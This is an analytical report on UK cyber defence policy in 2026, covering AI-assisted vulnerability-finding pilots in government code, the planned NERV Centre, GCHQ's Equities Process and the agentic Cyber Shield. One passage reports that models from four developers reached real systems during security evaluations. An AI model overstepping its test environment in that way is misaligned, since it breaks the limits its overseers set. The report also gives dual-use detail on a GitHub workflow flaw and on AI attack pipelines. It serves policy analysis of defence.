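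A fair test of how well AI models find flaws would give an old model and a new one the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Without such a test, nobody can say how many more flaws the NERV Centre would find by paying for the newest models than by running cheaper ones more often.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using AI, often cheap open models, to exploit known weaknesses faster and more persistently. If that pattern holds, a centre that found known but unrepaired flaws across the country could prevent more attacks than one that searched for new ones.

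### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results, with a post by Peter Haigh addressed to all organisations, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), an article on a technology site, quotes the post's main judgements. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into the networks of a proportion of British organisations, but it did not say how large a proportion. The organisations most at risk are those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard used for essential services.

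The NCSC also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, which fits Irregular's evasion scores. Detection helps only if somebody is watching and can respond in time, and a small council may have nobody on duty overnight.

The agency expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI's reporting suggests that these models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, which would mean the spring, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November. Attackers who run a model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards, so criminals could then use a comparable model without safeguards, the condition that made AISI's test seem artificial. The NCSC thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is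 probably out of date.

The NCSC first advises organisations to disconnect from the internet whatever does not need to be there and to move many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network. They should continuously monitor whatever is still exposed and patch it "within hours (rather than days)". The agency admits that little of this is new, but the timescale is very demanding for an organisation like the street-light council, which may have one person to test and install every update. The NCSC recommends replacing or removing old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until that is done, their owners should assume that an attacker may already be inside.

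## What automated scanning and AI have found in government systems

The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, but the government's published average is eight days, even for flaws that are usually simple to repair. The figure comes from the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which the science and technology department (DSIT) introduced in January 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government launches cyber profession to bolster public sector IT resilience* (2026), the service continuously scans 6,000 public sector bodies for about 1,000 types of vulnerability.

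A scanner of this kind typically sends requests to the systems an organisation exposes to the internet and compares the replies with a list of known weaknesses. It can check thousands of organisations, but it finds only the types of flaw on its list. When the service detects one, it sends the organisation "specific, actionable" guidance. The organisation is responsible for the repair, and the service tracks the case until it is resolved.

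### From about 50 days to eight

On 26 February 2026 the government first published results for the service. It said the service had cut fix times by 84%, from nearly two months to just over a week, and elsewhere put the new figure at eight days. For an 84% cut to end at eight days, "nearly two months" must mean about 50 days, which also fits the government's claim that fixes are now six times faster.

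It is less clear whether the government timed detection, repair or both. The announcement said serious weaknesses were "fixed six times faster", but also that a weakness could previously "go unnoticed for nearly two months" and that the service had cut this to eight days. *Cyber profession plans unveiled* (Trendall, 2026) likewise refers first to the time taken to address weaknesses and then to the time taken to identify them. Suppose a flaw used to go unnoticed for 45 days and staff then took five days to repair it. A scanner that spotted it at once would cut the total from 50 days to five, even though the repair still took five days. Faster detection and faster repair would both make the public safer, but only faster repair would show that public bodies can keep up when AI starts to send them many more warnings.

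The time figure also covers only weaknesses in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into the number of the computer that hosts it. The street-light council might, for example, close an old website but leave its DNS entry in place. An attacker who gained control of the abandoned destination could put up a fake page there, and residents would reach it through a genuine council address. The council can usually fix this by correcting or deleting one entry, without testing a patch or replacing an old system, so the eight days are little guide to how quickly it could do either.

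Trendall also reported that the backlog of vulnerabilities awaiting repair had fallen by three quarters, which is better evidence of progress than the average fix time. The average can improve while the number of open flaws grows, especially if staff fix the easy ones and leave the rest. HackerOne's *Advanced Cyber AI Changed the Threat Model* reports that on the company's platform, where organisations are notified of flaws, the average time to resolve a flaw improved by 54% over two years, but the backlog of confirmed, unresolved flaws grew by 131%.

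### The first AI pilot

A scanner that works from a list will miss mistakes unique to one department's software. In the first half of 2026, the government tried to find such mistakes with frontier AI. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the first of two pilots. The coordination centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran weekly hackathons for a month with nine government organisations. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with the teams.

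The teams searched public code repositories, which store programs' source code online. The government publishes new code by default, so attackers can read it too. Public code also suited the pilot because departments had checked it before publication and could send it to an AI company with little further review.

The coordination centre cited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress, but did not list the models the teams used. At least one department used a version of Anthropic's Claude. The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, and it described three of the results.

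- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the work of the one before. In one case an agent lowered the rating of a finding after it established that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line, confirmed whether the weakness was exposed and dealt with false alarms.
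- Another team started with four conventional scanners, Gitleaks, Trivy, Semgrep and Hadolint, which look for problems according to fixed rules. An AI model took the scanners' ranked results as leads and read the code against standard catalogues of weaknesses. Further agents tried to combine separate findings into a complete route of attack, and a last stage checked whether each finding was viable.
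- A third department had audited hundreds of its services. It turned the lessons into five "Claude Skills", reusable instructions that let different people repeat the same checks on any repository.

The teams produced 407 findings. The critical ones could have let attackers bypass a login, see data or run their own code. Some of the weaknesses were already known, with other controls in place to contain them, and some were new. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

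The coordination centre described in detail a critical flaw in a repository on GitHub, a website where outsiders can read code and propose changes. GitHub normally restricts the automated jobs that a proposal from an unknown contributor can start, but this protection did not apply to an old job in the repository that started when somebody posted a specially structured comment under a proposal. The job copied text from the comment into the settings for deploying the software, and a later step executed whatever the text contained. An attacker could have run code on the machine that carried out the job, taken the access tokens available there and perhaps used them to tamper with the repository.

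This is probably the flaw that was reported in the news in December. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) described a weakness that might have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. If the two are the same, the code would have run on the machine that helped build and deploy the service, and the attacker would have needed further steps to reach the service itself.

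### What went wrong in the pilot

The main difficulty was sorting the results, because the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Poorly targeted runs wasted tokens on unimportant code, and when review was weak, security teams that were already stretched had to do the sorting. Breaking the job into small, tightly defined tasks gave the best results and helped control false alarms and invented findings.

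The teams spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. This is cheap, but it excludes the time people spent building the tools, checking the findings and making the repairs. The coordination centre warned that "finding isn't the same as fixing", since each finding still had to join the department's usual patching queue.

It also concluded that how the teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose. With a good set-up, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. This supports Epoch AI's doubts that Mythos Preview was a major advance in finding flaws, and suggests that a department without the newest model could still get most of the benefit. The coordination centre did not publish scores for each model, so nobody outside the pilot can check how close they were.

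### From 407 findings to 1,352 vulnerabilities

In June the coordination centre promised a second phase with more departments, more models and closed code, which the public cannot read. On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that 1,352 vulnerabilities had been found and addressed in two pilots, across 548 repositories in 18 departments (Narayan, 2026).

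The second pilot is presumably the phase promised in June. If the total includes all 407 of the earlier findings, the second pilot contributed the other 945. The minister did not give separate results for it, name the models it used or say how much of the code was closed. He also said the pilots had helped organisations detect advanced threats, so some of the work may not have involved code.

The Cabinet Office's press release that day announced "over 1,000 vulnerabilities" at the top but called them "potential" vulnerabilities further down. It linked the claim to the June case study, which accounts for only 407 findings. A finding is a report that something may be wrong, so it may turn out not to be a vulnerability.

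The word "addressed" is just as imprecise. Staff may address a finding by repairing the code or by deciding that another control already contains the problem. The coordination centre said that departments in the first pilot had patched critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable, but it did not say they had patched all 407. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) nevertheless counted every finding as a vulnerability.

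| Figure | Date | What the government counted | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 407 | June | findings | public code of nine organisations |
| over 1,000 | 12 October | vulnerabilities, also called "potential" vulnerabilities | both pilots |
| 1,352 | 12 October | vulnerabilities found and addressed | both pilots, 18 departments |
| 500 | by 23 October | new vulnerabilities | parts of the public sector |
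| more than 1,300 | 1 December | the same 1,352 | both pilots, 18 departments |

On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the total as new, although Narayan had given Parliament the exact number seven weeks earlier. Readers could easily have thought these were additional flaws found since the PHP emergency.

### Are the 500 flaws part of the 1,352?

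Narayan gave the BBC his figure of 500 new vulnerabilities less than two weeks after the statement to Parliament. Fisher (2026) repeated it in *Kanishka Narayan warns UK on AI risks and 500 new vulnerabilities* without saying which bodies were affected, how serious the flaws were or who found them. "New" could mean that nobody knew of the flaws before, as Stan's October article on the £130m put it, or that the government had found them since 12 October.

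The 500 previously unknown flaws are probably part of the 1,352. The departments already knew about some of the weaknesses in the first pilot, so that count should be smaller than the full total. The extended programme would also have had to work very fast to find 500 more in under two weeks. When the culture department confirmed the results on 1 December, it still gave the October total, but it had been asked about the pilots and might not have counted flaws from other work.

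If the 500 are all among the 1,352, about 37% of the 1,352 were previously unknown. Otherwise, the two figures may overlap partly or not at all. The government has not explained the 500, so adding the figures to get a total of 1,852 flaws may count some of them twice.

### How many were serious, and how many were false alarms?

The government has not published a breakdown of the 1,352 flaws by severity or department, as Chapman pointed out. It says that departments have fixed all the critical ones and that it has no evidence of exploitation, but it hasn't said how many were critical. It also hasn't said how many false alarms there were, or whether staff removed them before counting the flaws.

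AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller, two-week test in which the institute's engineers used several models to search for misconfigurations in a test copy of their own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and they compared three methods. A model either read the source code, much as in the hackathons, explored the running system by itself, or worked under a security researcher who directed it and approved each action.

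Reading the source code produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate design compromises, and others were already addressed elsewhere in the code, which the model had not checked. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time.

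The other two methods both found a serious flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it required five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial detection system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions, while a more advanced one flagged some.

AISI tested a single platform, so its results can't establish a false-alarm rate for 18 departments. They suggest that severity labels from a model that has only read the code are unreliable until someone who knows the system has checked them. They also show that searching repositories can miss dangerous configuration errors in a running system.

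### Why a count is weak evidence of safety

The number of vulnerabilities found, 1,352, does not show how many remain. A high count may mean that the search was good, the code was bad or the teams looked at a lot of code. The average is about 2.5 per repository, but repositories vary enormously in size, and the same small mistake copied into fifty of them could count fifty times.

A second, independent search of the same code would help to estimate how many flaws the AI missed. Suppose that AI finds 60 real flaws in a department's code and human testers, who have not seen the results, find 40. If 30 of the testers' 40 are also on the AI's list, the AI seems to catch about three quarters of the flaws. The code would then contain about 80 flaws, of which the two searches together have found 70. But if only four are on both lists, the AI's 60 would be about a tenth of roughly 600 flaws, with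 some 500 still to find. The true number is probably higher than this method suggests, because both searches tend to find the flaws that are easiest to spot.

Outsiders have since searched government code too, though not in a controlled test. In November a researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in UK government code, according to Lojo (2026) in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*. Two days later, Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the security firm ControlPlane had found leaked login details and other weaknesses in the government's public code. The two articles may describe the same research. Months earlier, one of the hackathon teams had used Gitleaks, a tool for finding leaked login details. The outsiders may have looked at repositories that the pilots never covered, so their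 findings don't prove that the AI missed anything, but many flaws evidently remained.

It is also unclear from the pilots how much the AI added. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, quoted Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. The government has not published a comparison that would show this, though it may well be true. The team that fed scanner results to a model would have made some of its findings with the scanners alone.

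A fair comparison would randomly assign similar repositories to conventional scanners, human testers and an AI system, with the same budget for each, including staff time. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced a finding would decide whether it was real and how serious it was. The government could then compare the methods' cost per confirmed serious flaw. If scanners found most of these flaws for a tenth of the money, departments should run scanners everywhere first and keep AI for the most important systems.

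Another approach is to plant known flaws in code and count how many a tool finds. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that Aardvark, an OpenAI security agent, found 92% of the known flaws in such a test. The government's count cannot give such a proportion. But the 92% figure does not show how many false alarms Aardvark raised, and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

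### The extension

Narayan announced "an urgent extension" of the programme on 12 October, in the statement where he gave the total. The Government Cyber Unit, which ran the pilots, will continue to work with departments on weaknesses in their highest-risk systems. He called this a step towards a broader government capability for using AI in cyber defence. The Treasury announced the NERV Centre twelve days later. Narayan's statement did not include a budget. Chapman puts funding for the expansion at £24m, which appears to be the sum the Budget set aside for cyber security in public services.

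The case for the extension holds even if most of the 1,352 findings were minor. The GitHub flaw alone could have let an attacker tamper with an important service's code, and the teams found it in a month when they spent only £13,000 on tokens. It is harder to tell how far the programme can grow before the people who check and repair the findings run out of time. Closed code will add to their work, because departments have not cleared it for publication and will have to decide what they can safely send to an AI company.

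Three weeks after the announcement, the minister called a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and said that public bodies and companies were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is ‘extremely likely’*). He has not claimed that the pilots made the government safe. In late November a cyber attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered a review of the government's cyber defences after signs that the attackers may have used AI. The attack would count against the pilots only if the attackers got in through code that the teams had already searched.

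## The £70m NERV Centre

HM Treasury described the NERV Centre in one sentence, saying that it "will deploy AI tools to identify cyber vulnerabilities" across critical infrastructure and the economy. This covers finding flaws but not repairing them. Automated defence belongs to the Cyber Shield, which the NCSC describes in *Cyber Shield* (2026) as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". The division between the two is unclear, because the April plan for the Cyber Shield also included finding weaknesses.

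The centre's remit is "the economy", and Britain has more than five million private businesses, so £70m comes to less than £14 each. The centre will therefore have to rely on cheap, shallow checks for most organisations and examine only a small number in more depth.

The Budget places the centre at the NCSC, as Martin reported, but the Treasury's announcement gave no site, staff numbers, opening date or suppliers. It did not name the AI models the centre would use, set out its legal powers or explain whether companies would have to take part. The powers matter most, because they determine whether the centre can test systems from the inside, which would make it a new kind of public body, or can examine only what any outsider can see from the internet, which the NCSC already does more slowly.

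### What the NCSC already does

The NCSC published the rules for its own scanning in November 2022. It wanted to assess the whole country's vulnerability, help system owners understand their security from day to day, and respond to shocks such as a widely exploited zero-day. In the NCSC's example, its scanner asks a web server for a login page and finds "version X" in the reply. If version X has a known flaw that version Y fixes, the NCSC can infer that the server is vulnerable, and repeat scans show when the owner has updated it.

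This works only for systems hosted in the UK and reachable from the internet. It misses a server that a British council rents in Ireland, and everything behind a company's firewall. The NCSC checks only for flaws that are common or could do particular harm. Version numbers can also mislead, because some suppliers fix an old version without changing its number, which can make a safe server look vulnerable. Some owners hide the number altogether.

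The agency scans from two published addresses and tries to label its requests so that owners can tell who is scanning them. It stores the replies but designs its requests to collect as little personal data as possible. A senior technical professional verifies every probe, and staff test it in the NCSC's own environment before use. Owners can opt out by emailing a list of the addresses they want excluded.

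Scanning supports a wider set of services called Active Cyber Defence, most of which date from 2017. They give organisations free protection against common, unsophisticated attacks, and the NCSC at first aimed them mainly at the public sector. In August 2024 two NCSC directors, Whitehouse and Ellison, set out a new approach in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*. The NCSC would provide a service only where the market could not, and would try to hand most successful new services to industry or another part of government within three years. The directors began with services that help organisations find and reduce their exposure, which they thought was among the most efficient ways to improve security.

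The NCSC then tested commercial products for this purpose, as it describes in *Active Cyber Defence 2 ASM experiment*. It also decided to retire two of its own tools by 31 March 2026: Web Check, which looked for common weaknesses in websites, and Mail Check, which did the same for email settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* quotes the agency as saying that the decision followed from the 2024 principles. Seven months after that deadline, the Treasury announced £70m for a public centre in roughly the same field.

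The two decisions are compatible if the NERV Centre does something that companies cannot sell. A commercial product shows one customer its own weaknesses, while a national centre could compare thousands of organisations, notice that hospitals and water companies depend on the same faulty product, and use intelligence that GCHQ cannot share with a supplier. If the NERV Centre mostly gives individual firms lists of their exposed systems, it will be hard to reconcile with the NCSC's principles.

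Early Warning, one of two services that already warn owners, is free, but organisations have to register. *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks* lists three kinds of message: signs that an attacker is already inside, signs that criminals are misusing the organisation's network, and vulnerable services. The Cyber Resilience Pledge that ministers announced in April includes a promise to join Early Warning, according to *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*.

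The other service, a pilot called Proactive Notifications, also reaches organisations that have never registered. The internet security firm Netcraft runs it with the NCSC. According to Cyber Security News' *NCSC New Proactive Notifications Service Reports Vulnerabilities to System Owners*, Netcraft uses public information such as version numbers to look for software with known flaws, then emails the owners. The pilot concentrates on British domains and addresses, and CyberMaterial notes that it will not cover every system or every flaw.

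The Isle of Man, with about 85,000 people, offers something similar. CSC's *Vulnerability Advisory Service* regularly scans for weaknesses and sends the owner the affected address, a severity score and the public information about the flaw. Since an island that size can evidently afford basic scanning and warnings, the £70m should buy Britain considerably more.

### Exposure, and vulnerabilities in real time

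The centre's full name, the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, suggests two jobs. The first, measuring exposure, means knowing which systems an outsider can reach, what software they run and who owns them. Ownership is hard to establish because an internet address often belongs to a hosting company with thousands of customers. Software is also hard to identify, because a scanner may recognise a web server without detecting that it runs PHP, or that a street-light page on it comes from a particular small supplier.

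Organisations often don't have this information about themselves. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) noted that the NCSC was asking organisations, a week before the Treasury's announcement, how they approach the risk from their exposure to attack, or "external attack surface". By 14 November, after more reports of attacks by AI agents, Whitehouse was urging them to know, manage and reduce what attackers could reach.

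Real-time vulnerability work means identifying the systems affected by each new flaw as soon as it becomes known. With an up-to-date inventory, the centre could search its records instead of starting a new scan. On 21 October it could have given the NCSC a list of British servers that appeared to run the faulty versions of PHP, while the owners were still trying to find those servers.

This only works if the records are fresh. If every system is scanned once a week, the average record is three and a half days old, and some are almost seven. Attackers started trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the patch came out. The NCSC limits how often it scans so that it doesn't disrupt systems. A centre meant to work in real time will have to scan more often, persuade owners to report changes, or accept that parts of its map are out of date.

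### One hypothetical flaw, step by step

The government has not published a design for the centre, so the following example explains the work that any such body would have to do rather than how the NERV Centre will operate. It returns to the faulty street-light software, which 301 councils use.

Somebody first has to find the flaw. An AI model that can read the program's code might find the missing check within minutes. But the code belongs to the company, so the centre would need its consent or a copy licensed for testing. An outside researcher might also find the flaw. The NCSC set up a Vulnerability Research Initiative to work with such people, and ITPro's *Industry welcomes the NCSC’s new Vulnerability Research Initiative* reports mixed reactions. Kev Breen of the training company Immersive thought it sensible because so much expertise, especially in niche subjects, lies outside government.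 Kevin Robertson of the security firm Acumen Cyber warned that it could be "another flop", like earlier NCSC programmes he considered ineffective.

The next step is to check that the flaw is real. An AI system can set up a copy of the software, upload a harmless program disguised as a photograph and see whether the server runs it. A specialist should still confirm that the copy resembles what councils use. If the NERV Centre spent a tenth of its £70m on tokens, it would get about 219,000 findings at the first government pilot's rate of about £32 each. Checking them at one hour each would take one specialist more than 130 years of full-time work.

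The centre then has to rank the confirmed flaw against all the others. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An AI system can sort such a list by severity, the number of exposed systems and signs that attackers are interested, but officials have to decide whether protecting the personal data of residents in 301 council areas matters more than protecting the pumps of one water company, and they have to answer for that choice.

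To find the affected owners, an AI system could write a new probe that recognises the street-light page. Under the NCSC's current rules, a senior professional would have to verify the probe before anyone used it. Suppose the probe finds 250 of the 301 councils but misses 30 that rent servers abroad, 15 that have hidden the details it looks for, and six that have opted out. The company's customer list would identify the other 51, but the centre would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand the list.

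The centre should normally tell the company first and warn the 250 councils only when the patch is ready, because one careless email before then could alert attackers. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, it may be better to tell councils at once to switch off the page. A person should make that decision, since a wrong guess would either expose the councils or take a public service offline unnecessarily. AI can help to write clear instructions for each council, but the message also has to look genuine. The Proactive Notifications pilot sends plain-text emails with no attachments or requests for passwords or payment, according to Cyber Security News.

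Finally, the centre has to confirm that councils have fixed the flaw. An automated scan can show which councils have installed the new version, and the NCSC already tracks repairs this way. But some councils will have installed it after an attacker got in. The patch would close the upload page to new attackers without removing the one already inside, so somebody also has to examine the server. If a council ignores the warning, the centre can send another, but it would need a legal power to order the council to act, and the Treasury has announced none.

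### Permission to probe private networks

Checking which software version a public web page runs is close to what any visitor's browser does, but uploading a disguised program to a council's live server is very different, even if the program is harmless. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain access to a computer without authorisation. A security test is lawful when the owner has agreed to it, but the centre could not collect agreements from millions of businesses before each search.

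The NCSC keeps its existing scans shallow, identifies itself and lets owners opt out. This approach seems reasonable for version checks, but it leaves gaps in the map. If an operator of critical infrastructure opted out, the centre would lose sight of its systems, while everyone else, including attackers, could still scan them.

The NCSC relies on consent for deeper tests. In November 2026 it launched Cyber Adversary Simulation, a scheme in which trusted providers test the defences of critical organisations under realistic conditions. The NERV Centre could work the same way with a few hundred essential operators and scan the rest of the economy only from outside.

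State agencies can legally enter computers without the owner's consent. Some types of state hacking have needed a judge's permission since November 2018, as Vumetric's *GCHQ opens kimono for infosec world to ogle its vuln disclosure process* (2018) reported. Parliament designed these powers for intelligence and criminal investigations. Using them to search thousands of innocent companies in order to protect them would be a big step, and ministers have not proposed it.

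AI agents make permission harder to define. The NCSC can verify a fixed probe in advance because it knows what the probe will send. An agent chooses each action after seeing the reply to the last one, so nobody can approve the whole sequence beforehand. This is a practical concern, because models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations last summer. The centre could let agents experiment freely on test copies and allow only fixed, approved probes to touch live systems, but it would then miss some weaknesses that exist only in the live systems.

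### A central list of unrepaired flaws

If the centre works well, it will hold a list of vulnerable British systems with their owners' names, ranked by how much damage an attack could do. That list would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Governments have lost dangerous secrets of this kind before. In 2017 criminals used exploits stolen from the NSA in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across the NHS. Tech Monitor quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the attack an example of why government stockpiles of vulnerabilities are a problem. The comparison is imperfect because the NSA had kept exploits for flaws that Microsoft could have fixed earlier, while the centre would presumably collect flaws to get them fixed.

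The danger also depends on what the list contains. Attackers can scan the internet themselves, so they would gain little from a record that a council runs an old version of PHP. Unknown flaws and weaknesses inside a power company's network would be far more useful to them. The centre could keep these apart from the ordinary scan results, restrict who can combine them with owners' names, and delete the details after a repair. The NCSC's rule of collecting as little technical information as possible is a start, but the agency wrote it for version checks.

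Outside suppliers could add to the risk. On 28 November Whitehouse highlighted CORNERSTONE, a multi-year NCSC project to have industry deliver more of the agency's services. The NCSC says this is not simple outsourcing. But if the centre followed the 2024 principle and passed to another operator within three years, the NCSC would have to hand over the list too, or keep it and let the new operator see only parts.

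### Would an arm of GCHQ disclose every flaw?

GCHQ defends British systems through the NCSC and also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A previously unknown software flaw can serve either purpose. GCHQ can report it to the software's maker so that everybody gets a patch, but it then loses a way into foreign systems. It can use the flaw if it keeps it secret, but British users then remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

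The NCSC said in 2018 that it does "not disclose every vulnerability" it finds. That year, it and GCHQ first published the Equities Process, their procedure for deciding which ones to keep secret. An "equity" is a vulnerability known to GCHQ, which discloses it by default. To keep one secret, officials must find "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to Tech Monitor.

They weigh three things. The first is whether the flaw can be fixed or otherwise protected against, and whether disclosing it would itself do harm. The second is its intelligence value, including how far GCHQ depends on it. They weigh that value against the third, the defensive risk, which covers how likely somebody else is to find and exploit the flaw, who would be exposed and how bad the damage could be.

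A case can pass through three bodies. The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence community, including the NCSC. The Equity Board, which sits above the panel, includes other departments as required and usually has a chair from the NCSC. The Equities Oversight Committee, led by the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process works and can consider cases that the board refers to it. Officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

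Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that disclosing every flaw would be "naive". But he insisted that disclosure really was the default and that an exception needed a very good reason, such as an overriding intelligence case or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. A flaw that nobody can patch is a plausible example of that risk, since publishing it would help attackers and leave owners with no remedy.

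SecurityWeek found it somewhat reassuring that the NCSC's chief executive, whose job is to protect Britain, has the final say. But it also noted that the NCSC is part of GCHQ, that its chief executive at the time was also a GCHQ director, and that a committee had heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from this. GCHQ therefore ultimately employs both the people who want to use a flaw and the people who want it fixed.

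The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers, provides outside supervision of the Equities Process. The commissioner first took on this role at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations made it statutory on 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* records that the commissioner's staff watched one Equity Board meeting in 2019 and planned to attend at least one more the following year. This is real scrutiny, but the public cannot learn from it how many flaws GCHQ keeps or for how long.

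Most of what the NERV Centre finds would raise no such dilemma. If a hospital has not installed a published patch, the maker already knows about the flaw, and GCHQ gives up little by warning the hospital. The difficult cases are previously unknown flaws in widely used products. IPCO says the process covers flaws that analysts find at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government", so it would probably apply to those the NERV Centre finds.

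AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. GCHQ has to consider how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and two teams using AI found the PHP flaws within weeks of each other. A flaw that might once have stayed secret for years could now stay secret for only a month. AI could also find more flaws than the process can handle, because a panel of experts can carefully debate a few dozen but not several thousand. The centre would need a rule for routine cases, and immediate disclosure to the maker best fits GCHQ's stated default.

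Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC through the disclosure platform HackerOne are already exempt from the Equities Process, according to SecurityWeek, so GCHQ does not consider keeping them for its own use. The street-light flaw could therefore get different treatment depending on whether an independent researcher or the centre's own AI found it. Ministers could remove the difference by extending the exemption to every flaw the NERV Centre finds. Otherwise, a software company would have a good reason to refuse the centre access to its code.

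## The £60m National Cyber Shield

Ministers want the National Cyber Shield to go further than the NERV Centre. Its AI agents would not only find flaws in the networks that keep hospitals, power stations and government offices running, but also repair them and stop attacks. Nobody has built a system that does all of this, and the £60m pays only for the first phase of trying to build one.

### From a speech to a budget line

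Security Minister Dan Jarvis introduced the programme, then without a name or a budget, at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April. He said Britain would need AI defences that could find and deal with flaws by themselves, faster than any human could. He argued that the government had classified intelligence that companies could not replicate, while companies had the engineers and could move faster, so he asked the leading AI developers to build the defences jointly with the government. According to *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, he ruled out protecting critical infrastructure "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions". He did not call the plan a shield, but Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* used the name that day.

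The £90m in the same speech was separate. It will go through existing schemes over three years, according to the government's press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

On 27 May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, gave the agency's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park. She said GCHQ had developed "the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability" built on agentic AI, but gave few details. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported that officials planned to have the system running by about 2031. That date does not appear in the lecture, which ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) gives in full, so it probably came from a briefing to journalists and is best read as a hope.

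The NCSC published its plan on 7 July in a blog post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, and a capability director whom The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* names only as "Harry G." The agency said it would "test, iterate, scale", starting with people who defend networks in government and critical sectors. The plan had no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* reported that the plan also had no published cost and that the NCSC had not told journalists when it would start building the shield.

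The October funding was the programme's first published budget, but there were still no dates. The NCSC's Annual Review 2026 also has a chapter on the Shield, subtitled "Building the UK’s agentic cyber defence ecosystem". The word "ecosystem" suggests many products from many suppliers, rather than one system that the state owns and runs. The chapter's short description of the programme ends with "response", so it is unclear whether the Shield will still fix flaws, as Jarvis wanted in April.

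In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If that warning and the 2031 date for the full Shield are both right, the attacks could start more than two years before the full Shield is running, so the parts that work would have to go into use early.

### Red agents, blue agents and their owners

The colours come from security exercises, in which a red team attacks its own side to find weaknesses and a blue team defends. The NCSC wants AI agents to do both continuously. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and detecting threats among the jobs AI could do for defenders. Red agents would mainly help with hardening, and blue agents with detection.

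Suppose the street-light council had a red agent and a blue agent. The red agent would test a copy of the page and discover that it accepts any file. The blue agent would then block all uploads except photographs and search the server's records for suspicious files uploaded earlier. If it found one, it could cut the server off from the council's other machines. It would also warn the agents of the other 300 councils that use the software. The company would still have to write the patch, but the councils would be safer while they waited.

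This could go wrong in small ways. If the blue agent accepted only one common photo format, residents whose phones save pictures in another could no longer report broken lights. The council might not notice for days.

The council would control its own agents. The law firm Bird & Bird, in a summary published by Conventus Law, says the agents would work "under the control and authority of their owners", both inside and outside government. The council might, for example, let its blue agent block uploads automatically but require a person's approval before it took a server offline. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes standardised, approved tools that organisations could adopt.

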